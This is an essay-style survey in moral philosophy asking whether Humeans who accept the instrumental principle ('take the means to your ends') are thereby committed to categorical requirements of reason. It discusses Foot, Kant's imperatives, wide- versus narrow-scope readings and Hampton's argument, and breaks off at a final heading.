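# Does accepting instrumental rationality commit Humeans to categorical requirements of reason?

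## The argument and its terms

Practical reason is the capacity to work out what to do, as theoretical reason is the capacity to work out what to believe. Philosophers have long disagreed about its scope. Humeans, named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, hold that all of a person's reasons for acting depend on that person's own desires, ends or values. On this view, a woman who means to catch the 7:10 train can use reason to work out that she has to leave the house by half past six, but she can conclude that she ought to catch the train only if catching it serves something she already wants or values. Rationalists, the best known of whom are the followers of Immanuel Kant, think that people can also use reason to assess the ends themselves.

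The label "Humean" fits a group of modern philosophers better than it fits Hume, whose own view may have been more sceptical than theirs. Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, describes one strand of this modern work as defending a general theory of reasons for acting, often to show that moral reasons lack the unconditional status rationalists claim for them. If they do lack it, a person whose ends morality does not serve can ignore morality without any failure of reason.

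The rationalists' answer starts from a principle that most Humeans accept, "Take the means to your ends." This principle seems to bind people whatever they want, because it still applies when their ends change. Rationalists conclude that Humeans already accept one rule of this kind, and so can hardly reject moral rules simply for being of the same kind. The argument depends on several words that philosophers use in more than one way.

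### Ends, means and coherence

In this dispute, an end is something an agent intends or aims at, not merely something she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) points out that someone can coherently want a BMW without intending to do the kind of work that would pay for one. It would be incoherent, though, to intend to buy the car while refusing to do anything about the money. An agent also need not approve of her ends. Procrastinators, for example, can reason well about the means to ends they would not defend. Wallace (2001) notes in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* that they often show extraordinary talent in pursuing plans they themselves think dubious.

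A means is anything that helps bring about an end. Often it causes the end, as flicking a switch lights a room, but it can also be part of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata. The instrumental principle requires an agent to take the means he believes necessary to his ends or else give up those ends. A man who intends to go to Alaska but refuses to fly may have decided to go by sea. He violates the principle only if he believes that flying is the only way to get there, still intends to go, and still does not intend to fly. Even then, he can satisfy it by giving up the trip.

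People can fail to take the means to their ends even when they have the facts right, which counts against the view that accurate beliefs are enough and no separate practical rule is needed. The philosopher John Broome gives an example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells from a 1997 paper. A man knows that his hotel is on fire. He intends to live, and he knows that the open window is his only way out. He sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the flames consume him. Every belief he has about his situation is true, so correcting his information would not help him. The fault lies in how his beliefs and intentions fit together. The case is extreme, but Christine Korsgaard, one of the main rationalists in this debate, has pointed out that rage, depression and grief can have the same effect in ordinary life.

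Conversely, someone who wants a gin and tonic may mistake a bottle of petrol for gin and mix the drink. Her intentions fit her beliefs, and her only mistake is about what the bottle contains. Instrumental rationality therefore concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together, which makes the instrumental principle a structural requirement. It does not specify which ends to have, whereas a substantive requirement, such as "Do not torture", directs people to have or avoid particular ends, or to do particular acts.

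Because the principle is structural, following it can make a person coherent without making her actions good. A madman who intends to start a nuclear war, and knows that he must press a certain button to do it, is coherent if he intends to press the button. Philosophers who accept the instrumental principle disagree about whether he has any reason to press it. Those who think that reasons come from the agent's strongest desires may have to say that he does, while those who think that reasons come from what is really valuable will say that he does not. Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing between being coherent and having a reason, which participants do not always do.

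### Kant's two kinds of imperative

The word "categorical" comes from Kant. In the *Groundwork* (1785), also known by the older English title *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, he writes that all imperatives command either hypothetically or categorically. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as necessary for something else that the agent wills or might will. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, "without reference to another end".

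"If you intend to go to law school, take the admission test" is hypothetical because the demand lapses for anyone who loses interest in law school. "If someone is drowning nearby, help" is categorical, or at least most people mean it that way, since a bystander is not excused by saying that rescue serves none of her purposes. Later in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant distinguishes the two by motive. A categorical imperative excludes all interest as a motive, whereas a law that a person obeys for the sake of some interest is always conditional.

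Philippa Foot, a British philosopher who in 1972 defended the view that moral demands are hypothetical, noticed that the drowning case conflates two ideas. The first is that the demand applies to the bystander whatever her ends are, and the second is that she has a reason to comply whatever her ends are. The first can be true without the second. A rule of etiquette applies to people who care nothing for etiquette, and a club's rules apply to members who find them silly, but it does not follow that these people have any reason to obey. The etiquette rule may lack authority, the feature by which a standard gives people real reason to comply with it.

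In the argument against Humeans, a categorical requirement is one that applies to an agent whatever her ends or desires. This is looser than Kant's wording, because his categorical imperative singles out an action as necessary, which the instrumental principle does not do.

### Companions in guilt

The argument against Humeans is a "companions in guilt" argument, a name that comes from J. L. Mackie. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie defended the moral error theory, on which moral judgements are meant to state facts but no such facts exist. He wrote that the best move for anyone who disagreed was "to look for companions in guilt", which means finding something outside morality that has the feature the sceptic objects to in morality, but that the sceptic is not willing to give up.

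Cowie and Rowland's *Introduction* to a collection on these arguments starts with a simple example. Suppose someone concludes from widespread moral disagreement that there are no moral facts. People also disagree about the age of the earth. Most estimates put it at about 4.5 billion years, and young-earth creationists put it at about 6,000, but neither side infers that the earth has no age. So disagreement alone cannot show that there are no facts, in geology or in ethics.

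Such an argument makes two claims, which Cowie and Rowland call the companionship claim and the costliness claim. The companionship claim is that the sceptic's objection would also apply to the other subject. The costliness claim is that giving up the other subject would be so implausible or damaging that the objection must be wrong. Either claim can be false. In the 1980s and 1990s some philosophers offered colour as a companion, arguing that colours depend on human senses and yet colour judgements can be correct or incorrect. Critics replied that colour judgements aren't about what anyone ought to do or think. Since then philosophers have mostly looked for companions that, like morality, involve an "ought".

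The best-known of these is reasons for belief. Terence Cuneo developed this version in *The Normative Web* (2007), and the survey *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* sets it out as follows: if the moral error theory is true, so is an error theory about reasons for belief; the error theory about reasons for belief is false; therefore the moral error theory is false. The first premise is supported by the thought that good evidence seems to give a person reason to believe something whether or not she would like to believe it, which is the feature that error theorists find suspicious in moral reasons. The second is supported by the thought that, without reasons for belief, there would be no reason to believe the moral error theory either. Some error theorists reject the first premise and compare reasons for belief to the rules of chess, which can require a player to move her queen without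 giving anyone a real reason to play. Others reject the second premise. They accept the error theory about reasons for belief and say that there can still be decisive evidence for a claim, even if evidence gives no one a reason to believe it.

The instrumental version changes the companion. It takes a requirement on action, which leaves less room for the reply that believing and acting answer to different standards. It also takes something that Humeans rely on in their own theory. An error theorist about morality could, at a pinch, do without reasons for belief, but a Humean who gives up on means and ends has very little theory of practical reason left. In that respect the costliness claim looks stronger here. The companionship claim looks weaker, because the instrumental principle is structural and moral requirements are substantive, so the two differ in a way that might matter. Cuneo's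 companion has less of this problem, since evidence can favour one particular belief over another. (Fletcher, in *Pain for the Moral Error Theory?*, proposes yet another companion, judgements about what is good or bad for a person, but many philosophers tie those judgements to the person's desires, and a Humean will be happy to agree.)

### The argument in steps

Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, attributes the argument against Humeans to Thomas Nagel, Jean Hampton and Korsgaard. He says it starts from the claim that the authority of the instrumental principle cannot depend on any particular desire, because the principle is supposed to hold whatever one desires. According to the paper's abstract, once Humeans grant one such norm, "there seems to be no principled reason for not allowing others".

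- P1. Reason requires every agent to take the necessary means to her ends, whatever those ends are.
- P2. A requirement that holds whatever one's ends are is a categorical requirement.
- P3. So whoever accepts the instrumental principle accepts a categorical requirement.
- P4. Whoever accepts one categorical requirement cannot dismiss others merely for being categorical.
- C. So Humeans cannot dismiss moral requirements merely for being categorical.

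P1 is a short form of the instrumental principle, and as with the full principle, an agent can comply by giving up the end. Two cases from Kant show its appeal: a doctor who intends to cure a patient and a poisoner who intends to kill a victim. The doctor and the poisoner are incoherent in the same way if they keep their intentions but refuse the step they believe necessary. Broome, in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, goes as far as to say that such a person is "necessarily irrational".

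Philosophers largely agree that such people violate *some* requirement, but they agree much less about what it is and whether anyone ought to comply with it. This disagreement affects the whole argument, because "requires" has to mean the same thing throughout. If it means only that the incoherent agent falls short of a standard, P1 is hard to deny, but a Humean can reply that morality is also a standard people fall short of and ask why they should care. If it means that the agent has a real reason to be coherent, P1 would give rationalists what they need, but many philosophers reject it.

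P2 is close to a definition. P3 follows from P1 and P2, assuming that whoever accepts the principle accepts it as P1 states it. P4 introduces the companions-in-guilt reasoning, but because of the word "merely", it rules out only one ground for rejecting moral requirements. C also depends on Humeans accepting the instrumental principle, which most but not all do.

### What the conclusion leaves open

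C removes the objection that moral requirements are suspect because they are categorical, but it does not show that any moral requirements exist. A Humean can grant C and still reject them because nobody has produced a convincing argument for them, or because people's moral opinions have a better explanation. Richard Joyce, an error theorist, complains that defenders of companions-in-guilt arguments confuse a position with one argument for it. Luke Elson, in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, grants the point but replies that almost all error theorists rest their case largely on the strangeness of moral properties. How much Humeans lose by granting C likewise depends on how much of their case against morality rests on the complaint that moral demands are categorical.

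Korsgaard makes a different and more ambitious claim in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, that the instrumental principle *depends* on requirements about ends. She argues that unless some principles direct people to adopt certain ends, there can be no requirement to take the means to any. If Korsgaard is right, Humeans cannot keep the instrumental principle while rejecting every requirement on ends, whatever their grounds for rejecting them. C, by contrast, relies on a likeness between the two kinds of requirement. Even Korsgaard's argument would not establish moral requirements unless the ends in question were also shown to be moral ones.

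Humeans commonly add to the instrumental principle the claim that practical reason requires nothing else. This added claim, the closure clause, is Korsgaard's target. The principle does not contain the clause, and a person can always follow the principle without having any view about the clause. C weakens the case for the clause by removing one popular reason for believing it.

Humeans can reject P1, P2 or P4. Those who reject P1 deny that there is any general instrumental requirement. Finlay does this, and tries to explain the force of means-end reasoning by the agent's desires, taken one at a time. Others keep a standard of coherence but treat it as a description of an agent who is functioning well, which gives nobody a reason to comply on a given occasion.

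Critics of P2 accept that the principle applies to everyone but deny that this makes it categorical in any sense that should worry a Humean. It matters here whether the principle has wide scope (one ought to take the means if one has the end) or narrow scope (if one has the end, one ought to take the means), because on the narrow reading each demand still applies to an agent only because she has the relevant end.

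The remaining replies grant P3 and reject P4. Humeans who reply this way accept only one categorical requirement, so they must explain what is special about it. James Dreier, for example, argues that an agent who will not reason from ends to means cannot be given reasons for anything, so accepting the instrumental principle is a condition of having reasons at all. Other Humeans could appeal to the distinction between structural and substantive requirements, and say that they only ever objected to requirements about what to want.

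## In what sense the instrumental principle is categorical

P2 looks like the safest step in the argument. It says that a requirement that holds whatever one's ends are is a categorical requirement, and few people would pick a fight with a definition. But philosophers use the word "categorical" for at least four different features of a requirement:

- It applies to every agent.
- It applies to an agent whatever she desires.
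- It prescribes a particular end or action.
- It has authority over an agent whatever she desires, so that she has real reason to comply.

Rationalists think that moral requirements have all four features. But a rule can have some without the others, and a Humean who complains that moral requirements are categorical may have only one feature in mind, usually authority.

Kant's rule of prudence, for example, says that everyone ought to look after their own happiness. It applies to every agent, but only because of what each agent wants. Schroeder (2005) explains in *The Hypothetical Imperative?* that Kant classed this rule as hypothetical because he took a person's happiness to be whatever would fulfil her ends, so acting for her own happiness is always a means to ends she has. Club rules, by contrast, apply to members whatever they want, but only to members. A rule against bringing dogs into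 the dining room applies to members who adore dogs, but not to people who never joined.

### Rules that apply without giving reasons

Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* distinguishes a requirement's applying to someone from its having authority by examining how people use the word "should". If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train because we think he is going home, we take the advice back when we learn that he is going somewhere else. But a club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room does not take it back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care about his reputation there, and the same is true of "should" in matters of etiquette.

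If "categorical" means only that a rule applies whatever one desires, the rules of etiquette are categorical. Kantians do not want to say that, so Foot asks what else they could mean. She suggests that etiquette lacks "any automatic reason-giving force". Etiquette requires a man to answer a third-person invitation in the third person, but he may be right that he has no reason to bother. Kantians suppose that moral considerations, by contrast, give everyone a reason, but Foot complains that they often repeat this without explaining it.

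Foot's slightly earlier paper, *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative*, turns the complaint into a dilemma. Either people can create reasons for acting by making up silly rules and attaching an unconditional "should" to them, or an unconditional "should" does not by itself give anyone a reason. The first option is absurd, and if the second is true, anyone who thinks that morality gives reasons to people who do not care about it has to say what morality has that etiquette lacks. Foot later gave up her comparison between morality and etiquette, as Women in Parenthesis (2021) notes in an article for teachers. The dilemma still holds, because it requires only that some rules apply to people without giving them reasons.

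The argument against Humeans faces the same dilemma. If the instrumental principle applies to people whatever they desire, it shares that feature with morality, but also with etiquette. Humeans never denied that such rules exist. The rationalists' argument succeeds only if the principle also has authority.

Rationalists can find some support in Foot herself. In explaining why an amoral man need not be irrational, she counts an action as irrational when the agent "in some way defeats his own purposes". So Foot treats failure to take the means as a defect of reason, while denying that villainy is one. A rationalist will ask what justifies this difference. A Humean can reply that a man who defeats his own purposes fails by a standard he set himself, whereas the rules of etiquette come from other people. Whether that reply works depends on whether the instrumental principle draws its force from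 the agent's purposes, which depends on how one reads the principle.

### Wide and narrow scope

"If you have an end, you ought to take the means" can mean two things. Let E be the statement that an agent intends some end, let M be the statement that she intends the means, and read O(...) as "she ought to see to it that ...". The two readings are:

- Wide scope: O(if E then M)
- Narrow scope: if E then O(M)

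In the wide-scope reading, the "ought" covers the whole conditional, so the agent has to avoid a certain combination of attitudes. In the narrow-scope reading, the condition falls outside the "ought", which covers only the means. The full principle also includes the agent's belief that the means is necessary. If B stands for that belief, the wide-scope reading is "O(if E and B, then M)" and the narrow-scope reading is "if E and B, then O(M)".

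Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, has a convenient case. You are at a fair, you intend to ride the rollercoaster, and you believe that you have to stand in line to do so. Something has gone wrong if you still do not intend to stand in line. Since each of the three attitudes can be present or absent, there are eight combinations:

| Intends to ride | Believes queueing is necessary | Intends to queue | Wide scope | Narrow scope |
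|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Complies | Complies |
| Yes | Yes | No | Violates | Violates |
| Yes | No | Yes | Complies | No demand |
| Yes | No | No | Complies | No demand |
| No | Yes | Yes | Complies | No demand |
| No | Yes | No | Complies | No demand |
| No | No | Yes | Complies | No demand |
| No | No | No | Complies | No demand |

On both readings, the only violation is the row where E and B are true and M is false. The wide-scope requirement is that "if E and B, then M" be true of you, so you meet it if you do not intend to ride, do not believe that you have to queue, or do intend to queue. Seven of the eight combinations meet it. The narrow-scope requirement applies only in the top two rows. Someone in the bottom row, who is at home and has never thought about rollercoasters, complies with the wide-scope requirement and is not subject to the narrow-scope one.

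The two principles identify the same mistake. Philosophers argue over them because the principles have different implications for what else is true of the person, both while she is making the mistake and after she has stopped.

### The physician and the poisoner

On the narrow reading, anyone in the top two rows ought to intend to queue. This follows by *modus ponens*, which lets us infer "q" from "if p then q" together with "p". Philosophers call this step detachment, because it separates the "ought" about the means from its condition. The wide-scope reading does not allow detachment, because "ought" behaves like "necessarily" here. Rippon gives a parallel in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But even if the cat is on the mat, it does not follow that something is necessarily on the mat, since the mat could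 have been empty.

In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that a physician's prescription for curing and a poisoner's for killing are of equal value, in that each serves its purpose perfectly. Suppose the physician believes that only digitalis will cure his patient, and the poisoner believes that only arsenic will kill his victim. The narrow reading implies that the physician ought to intend to give digitalis, which sounds right, but also that the poisoner ought to intend to give arsenic, which sounds terrible.

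On the wide reading, neither conclusion follows. Each man must not keep his aim and his belief while refusing the step he thinks necessary, but the poisoner can comply by deciding not to kill anyone. The physician can also comply by abandoning his patient. If he ought not to do that, the reason has to come from somewhere other than the instrumental principle.

On the narrow reading, people can create reasons simply by forming intentions, which Rippon calls the bootstrapping problem. For example, a person with no reason to drink a glass of petrol could acquire one by adopting the bizarre aim of filling his stomach with any liquid.

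The narrow-scoper can weaken the principle, so that intending an end gives the agent only *a* reason to intend the means, which other reasons can outweigh. Way replies that the weaker principle no longer explains what is wrong with the person who insists on riding but will not queue. People have reasons to do far more than they ever do, so failing to do something one has a reason to do is not generally a mistake.

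The weaker principle also seems to give the poisoner some reason to fetch the arsenic. Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, thinks this is easier to accept than it sounds. When someone says there is a reason to do something, listeners assume the reason is worth weighing, so very weak reasons sound like no reasons at all. For example, the claim that you have a reason to eat your car seems plainly false until Schroeder adds that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and that this is about as poor as reasons get. The poisoner's reason could be of this kind. This argument makes bootstrapping somewhat less objectionable, but it makes Way's objection harder to meet. A poisoner who keeps his murderous intention and will not buy arsenic is just as incoherent as a dithering physician, and a reason of almost no weight cannot explain that incoherence.

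Wide-scopers have trouble blocking detachment entirely. Joseph Raz argues that a reason to bring about one thing or another is also a reason to bring about each of them. If so, a reason to either abandon the murder or intend to give arsenic is a reason to intend to give arsenic. John Broome replies with the example of a man who has reason to stop feeling hungry, and who could do so by eating a sandwich or by killing himself. Raz's principle implies that the man has some reason to kill himself. Broome thinks this implication refutes the principle, but Raz accepts it.

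The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes a further difficulty, in which a ruler intends to stay in power, believes that he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival, and cannot give up either the intention or the belief. He can then comply with the wide-scope requirement only by intending the killing. If people ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought to do, then he ought to intend it. Michael Bratman has suggested that there is no reason to be coherent in such cases, because that reason comes from the value of governing oneself, and a person who cannot revise his ends is not governing himself. The wide reading handles ordinary poisoners better than the narrow one, since they can change their minds, but it does not solve the bootstrapping problem without a further view about when a reason for one thing is also a reason for another.

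### Complying and escaping

The readings also differ over what happens when the poisoner relents. On the wide reading, he complies with the requirement. On the narrow reading, the requirement no longer applies to him, just as a promise no longer binds someone whose friend has released him from it. Schroeder, who uses the promise example, thinks the narrow reading is right about this. Someone released from a promise does nothing wrong by not doing what he promised, but he hasn't kept the promise.

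Schroeder (2012), in *Hypothetical Imperatives*, makes the same point with traffic law. Suppose New York bars drivers from turning right at a red light. A driver in New York who waits for green complies with the law. A driver in Cairo who turns right on red does not break it, but she is not complying with it either, since New York has no jurisdiction over her. One could describe the law as a command to everyone on earth to either stay out of New York, not drive, or not turn right on red. That description correctly identifies who has broken the law, but it is a poor account of what the legislature did because it gives the legislature authority over people in Cairo.

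The comparison isn't decisive, since it assumes that requirements of reason have something like a territory. Wide-scopers think these requirements apply to every rational agent, and that leaving the territory would mean ceasing to be one. Their view also has some intuitive support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person seems to satisfy *some* requirement by escaping incoherence, however she does it, and on the narrow reading, no requirement applies to someone who has dropped the end.

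"However she does it" may be too permissive, though. The poisoner could also keep his aim and stop believing that he needs arsenic, only because he dislikes going to the chemist. On the wide reading he then complies, but this looks more like wishful thinking than rationality. A wide-scoper can say that he has broken a different requirement, one about believing what the evidence supports, but he has still satisfied the instrumental principle as fully as if he had got the arsenic or given up the murder.

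### Was Kant a wide-scoper?

For P2, the important difference between the readings is who each one binds. Schroeder's 2005 paper on Kant writes them out in full, with x for an agent and e for an end:

- Wide scope: for every x and every e, x ought (if x wills e, then x takes the means to e).
- Narrow scope: for every x and every e, if x wills e, then x ought (x takes the means to e).

In the narrow-scope formula, the condition "if x wills e" determines who is under the demand, whereas in the wide-scope formula it is part of what is demanded. The wide-scope demand therefore applies to every agent, whatever her desires or ends. Schroeder writes that it sounds "very much like a special kind of categorical imperative".

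Thomas Hill, in a 1973 article called *The Hypothetical Imperative*, argued that Kant himself believed in a requirement like this. Kant gives many hypothetical imperatives, which tell people with particular ends to do particular things, such as attending classes if they aim to graduate. Hill thought that a single principle lies behind them all, which he called the Hypothetical Imperative, with capitals to match Kant's Categorical Imperative. It requires every rational agent to take the necessary means to an end or give up the end. It doesn't require someone who intends murder to carry it out, because they can give up that end instead. According to Schroeder, Hill's reading became probably the most mainstream interpretation of Kant.

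Schroeder thinks Hill's reading of Kant is mistaken, and gives three arguments from Kant's text. The most important starts from Kant's claim that only the moral imperative's possibility needs explaining, because, unlike hypothetical imperatives, it does not rest on a presupposition. If Hill is right, every hypothetical imperative rests on a requirement that binds everyone unconditionally, so hypothetical imperatives should have puzzled Kant for the same reason.

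Kant also distinguishes imperatives for ends that someone has from imperatives for ends that she might have. The distinction makes no difference to what she ought to do on the wide reading, but it is decisive on the narrow reading, because there is no imperative without the end. Kant later decided that his term for the second group, "problematic imperatives", was contradictory, and a narrow-scoper should agree.

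The remaining argument concerns Kant's claim that hypothetical imperatives are analytic, meaning that one can find the predicate by analysing the subject, as one finds "unmarried" in "bachelor". Kant analyses the concept of *willing an end* and, on Schroeder's reading, finds in it that one ought to will the means. That is a truth about people who will ends. To show that the wide-scope principle is analytic, Kant would have had to analyse the concept of an agent instead.

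On a narrow-scope reading, Kant would still have to explain why the poisoner isn't required to take the means to poisoning someone. Schroeder answers that, for Kant, nobody can really will an immoral end. People can choose such ends, as an animal pursues whatever it desires, but the will in the full sense gives laws to itself, and an end that fails the test of the Categorical Imperative cannot come from it. The poisoner therefore never meets the narrow-scope principle's condition of willing the end, so the principle doesn't require the poisoner to take the means.

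This solution fits rather poorly with the passage about the physician and the poisoner, where Kant compares their prescriptions and sets aside whether either end is good. Schroeder could answer that the passage concerns only what someone *would* have to do to achieve a possible end. Rippon (2014), in *Were Kant's Hypothetical Imperatives Wide-Scope Oughts?*, defends the wide-scope interpretation, arguing that it is compatible with all three textual claims and that Schroeder's reply to bootstrapping is incomplete.

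Kant offers little support for P2 on either interpretation. If Schroeder is right, Kant did not think that hypothetical imperatives involved any categorical requirement. If Hill and Rippon are right, Kant accepted a requirement that binds everyone whatever their ends, and still thought that moral requirements posed a special problem, so he must have had some further feature in mind. Hill spends most of his article on what such features might be. Jean Hampton, whose own version of the argument against Humeans relies on this point, concluded instead that Kant was wrong to find hypothetical imperatives easier to explain.

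### Whoever joins the club must pay

A Humean can accept the narrow reading and reject P2 by comparing the principle to a club rule. "Whoever joins the club must pay the dues" is true of everyone, including people who have never heard of the club, but it requires only members to pay. Similarly, "whoever has an end must take the means" can be true of every agent, although no agent has to do anything until she has an end. The principle is then a universal truth about when requirements arise, and those requirements are hypothetical. Schroeder likewise thinks the narrow-scope principle "is not a requirement."

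Schroeder (2005), in *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, finds the same ambiguity in an older dispute. Some theologians held that people ought to do things only because God commands them. Ralph Cudworth, a seventeenth-century English philosopher, objected that God's commands could not oblige anyone unless people already ought to obey God, and that God could not create this obligation by commanding it. Schroeder replies that "you ought to do what God commands" can mean that there is one thing everybody ought to do, namely obey God. It can also mean only that if God commands something, people ought to do it, which could be true even if God had never commanded anything and nobody had any obligations. The theologians need only the second meaning, and so does the narrow-scope Humean.

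The rationalist can reasonably ask why the conditional is true. Club members have to pay because they agreed to when they joined, and people ought to keep their agreements. That last "ought" applies to everyone, member or not. Schroeder describes a student, Rachel, whose professor tells her to write every morning about whatever she is thinking about. When she is thinking about Phil's smile, she ought to write about it, but only because she already ought to do the assignment. If every "ought" that depends on a condition works like Rachel's, there must be something that every agent ought to do before she has any particular end, and the obvious candidate is to take the means to her ends or give them up. The narrow-scope principle would then rest on the wide-scope one, and the club comparison would not help the Humean.

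But not every conditional needs such a foundation. If Marcus is in Milwaukee, he is north of Chicago. This is true because Milwaukee is north of Chicago and being north of Chicago just *is* being somewhere north of it, not because Marcus is already north of some other place. Similarly, a Humean can say that for someone to have a reason to act just is for the action to stand in the right relation to what she wants. Schroeder has developed a theory of this kind, in which desires explain reasons. On such a view, the conditional needs no further "ought" to explain it.

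That reply commits the Humean to an account of reasons in terms of something else, and an objection of Cudworth's applies to such accounts. If "you ought to do it" simply meant "God commands it", it would be pointless to ask whether one ought to do what God commands, and it plainly isn't. Likewise, the poisoner who knows that he wants his victim dead and that arsenic is the only way can sensibly ask whether he has any reason to buy it. The objection is weaker than it looks, because two descriptions can pick out the same thing without being synonyms, as "water" and "H₂O" do. But Humeans who give this reply still have to defend their theory of what reasons are, and they cannot derive it from the instrumental principle.

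In a 2012 paper, Schroeder suggests a different foundation, drawn from Kant. Each agent has authority over herself, much as the New York legislature has authority over drivers in New York. When she intends an end, she exercises that authority and commits herself to the means until she gives up the end. This account avoids the question of who could have laid down a law for every rational agent. It also explains why intentions should matter more than idle wishes, since wishing for a BMW doesn't commit anyone to saving up for one. But it assumes that agents have the authority to bind themselves, which Schroeder allows may need its own argument, so it won't satisfy a sceptic who asks why having an end should bind her at all.

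The wide-scope principle leaves a similar question open, because it requires everyone to be coherent without explaining what reason they have to be. Niko Kolodny has pressed this point, and Way concedes that the obvious answers fail. A person may benefit in the long run from being disposed to take the means to her ends, but a reason to have that disposition is not necessarily a reason to act on it every time. Bratman's appeal to the value of self-government does cover particular occasions, but a Humean will ask whether it also covers people who do not care about governing themselves. If it does, Bratman has found a reason that does not depend on the agent's desires, which Humeans say cannot exist. If it does not, the principle may apply to everyone but have authority only over people with the right desires.

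## Hampton on the authority of instrumental norms

Jean Hampton, an American moral and political philosopher, thought that Humeans already rely on an authority that does not depend on desire. In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), she gives the fullest defence of P4, the claim that whoever accepts one categorical requirement cannot dismiss others merely for being categorical. She opposes two assumptions common in philosophy and the social sciences, that we can understand instrumental reasons without appealing to objective authority and that a scientific view of the world needs no such appeal.

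Hampton died in April 1996, before finishing the book. Richard Healey, who prepared the manuscript for publication, writes in the *Editor's Preface* (1998) that she had significantly revised only the first three of its nine chapters. Her main argument about instrumental norms is in the fourth, so it comes from a draft she had not significantly revised.

### Mackie's charge of queerness

Hampton was answering an objection that Mackie had made famous in *Ethics*. Mackie thought that people who make moral judgements attribute a peculiar feature to actions. Anyone who recognised this feature would have a reason to act, and would feel some pull to do so, whatever she wanted. Mackie called such features "queer" because they would be unlike anything else we know of. The boiling point of alcohol, for example, gives nobody a reason to act regardless of what she wants. He added that people would need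 an equally odd faculty to detect such features, and concluded that the features do not exist.

He had no such worry about hypothetical imperatives. On his view, "If you want to reach Leeds by noon, take the 9:15" rests on the traveller's desire and a causal connection between catching the train and arriving on time, both of which are compatible with science.

Hampton, in *Naturalism and Moral Reasons*, asks why so many people think that moral theories as different as Aristotle's, Kant's and Bentham's fail to pass "scientific muster". Her answer, in the book's third chapter, *Reasons' Authority* (1998), is that defenders of these theories believe some norms give people reasons with objective authority, meaning roughly that the authority does not depend on what those people want or on what their culture has taught them. Hampton calls this belief normative objectivism. Someone could be an objectivist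 about the norms for forming beliefs and a sceptic about moral norms, or the other way round. But a naturalist thinks that we should believe only in what science can recognise, so if science cannot recognise objective authority, a consistent naturalist has to reject it for all norms.

### The authority of an instrumental "ought"

According to Hampton's fourth chapter, *Instrumental Reasons* (1998), the instrumental theory holds that reason's only practical role is to work out and recommend the action that best achieves the agent's end. Recommending an action takes more than working out that it is the best means. It is a fact of dentistry that only a filling will save a certain tooth, but recommending the filling also requires an "ought", and Mackie's account of the 9:15 example does not explain where that "ought" comes from.

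Suppose that Nora intends to keep her tooth and believes that she needs a filling, but will not book an appointment. Her friends tell her that she ought to book one or resign herself to losing the tooth. She already knows that fillings save teeth and that she wants to keep this one. Their point is that she is making a mistake and has a reason to correct it, which is more than they would say about a club member who ignores a silly rule. So they treat the instrumental "ought" as having authority over her.

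The obvious source of this authority is Nora's desire to keep the tooth. That desire explains why she should see a dentist rather than a barber, but it is less clear that it explains why she should do what serves her desires at all. If she had wanted something else, her friends would have criticised her in the same way for refusing the means to it.

Hampton denies that this authority comes from a further desire to be rational, and there are two good grounds for denying it. First, some people lack that desire. Nora may take pride in being unreasonable, but her friends would not withdraw their criticism on learning this, whereas they would withdraw advice about a train from someone who had cancelled the trip. Second, if Nora does want to be rational, booking the appointment becomes a means to that end too, and we still need to know why she ought to take the means to it, a question that appealing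 to a third desire would only raise again.

Hampton concludes that the instrumental "ought" has authority over people whatever they want, which is the feature Mackie found queer in moral norms. Anyone who rejects moral norms because of that feature must therefore also reject instrumental norms. This gives P4 the support it needs, because the comparison concerns authority, which rules of etiquette lack.

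Hampton's argument works better against an appeal to the desire to be rational than against an appeal to Nora's desire to keep the tooth. A Humean who explains reasons by desires, as Schroeder does, needs no further rule to connect Nora's desire with her reason to book. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, points out that Humeans have always held two separate claims. The first is that reasons pass from ends to means, which hardly anyone disputes, and the second is that reasons originate in what the agent desires or values. Critics often observe that the second claim is not itself an instruction about means, but it is still part of the Humean theory.

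This reply leaves the Humean with a problem on either reading of "Nora has a reason to book". If it means only that booking would serve something Nora wants, it states facts about her desires and her dental care that she already accepts, and it is hard to see why her friends' remark should count as criticism. If it means more than that, the Humean has to explain what more it means and why that is scientifically acceptable. Hampton's argument is most troublesome for Humeans who want instrumental reasons to be both compatible with naturalism and genuinely binding.

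### The comparison with logic

Mintoff (1998), in *Defending Instrumental Reason*, replies that instrumental reasoning is no more problematic than deduction. A man might believe that all Sunday trains run late and that today is Sunday, but deny that today's train will be late. He is making a mistake whatever he would like to believe, and few people infer from this that logic involves strange properties unknown to science. If his mistake doesn't involve such properties, Nora's need not either.

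This would be a good reply to someone who found instrumental norms spooky, but Hampton thought that both instrumental and moral norms were legitimate. By her classification, anyone who thinks that deductive norms have authority over people regardless of what they want is a normative objectivist, so the comparison with deductive norms seems to give her another companion in guilt for moral norms. The comparison helps the Humean only if deductive and instrumental norms are unobjectionable in some way that moral norms are not.

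Instrumental norms do differ from moral norms in one respect. Part of the scientific objection, as *Instrumental Reasons* states it, is that human beings have no special "sight" that could tell them what their ends in life should be. Nobody needs such sight to notice that Nora's intentions, or the man's beliefs about trains, do not fit together. But another part of the objection is that science does not recognise anything with "inherent prescriptive power", and this applies to a norm of coherence as much as to a norm against torture. So a Humean can still ask how anyone could know which ends are right, but she cannot treat the authority of moral norms as absurd while taking the authority of instrumental norms for granted.

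A naturalist who is puzzled by authority should also be puzzled by the norm that people should not accept the premises of a valid argument while denying its conclusion. This norm is separate from the fact that "today's train will be late" follows from the other two propositions. That fact does not by itself require anyone to believe anything.

### From thirst to the vending machine

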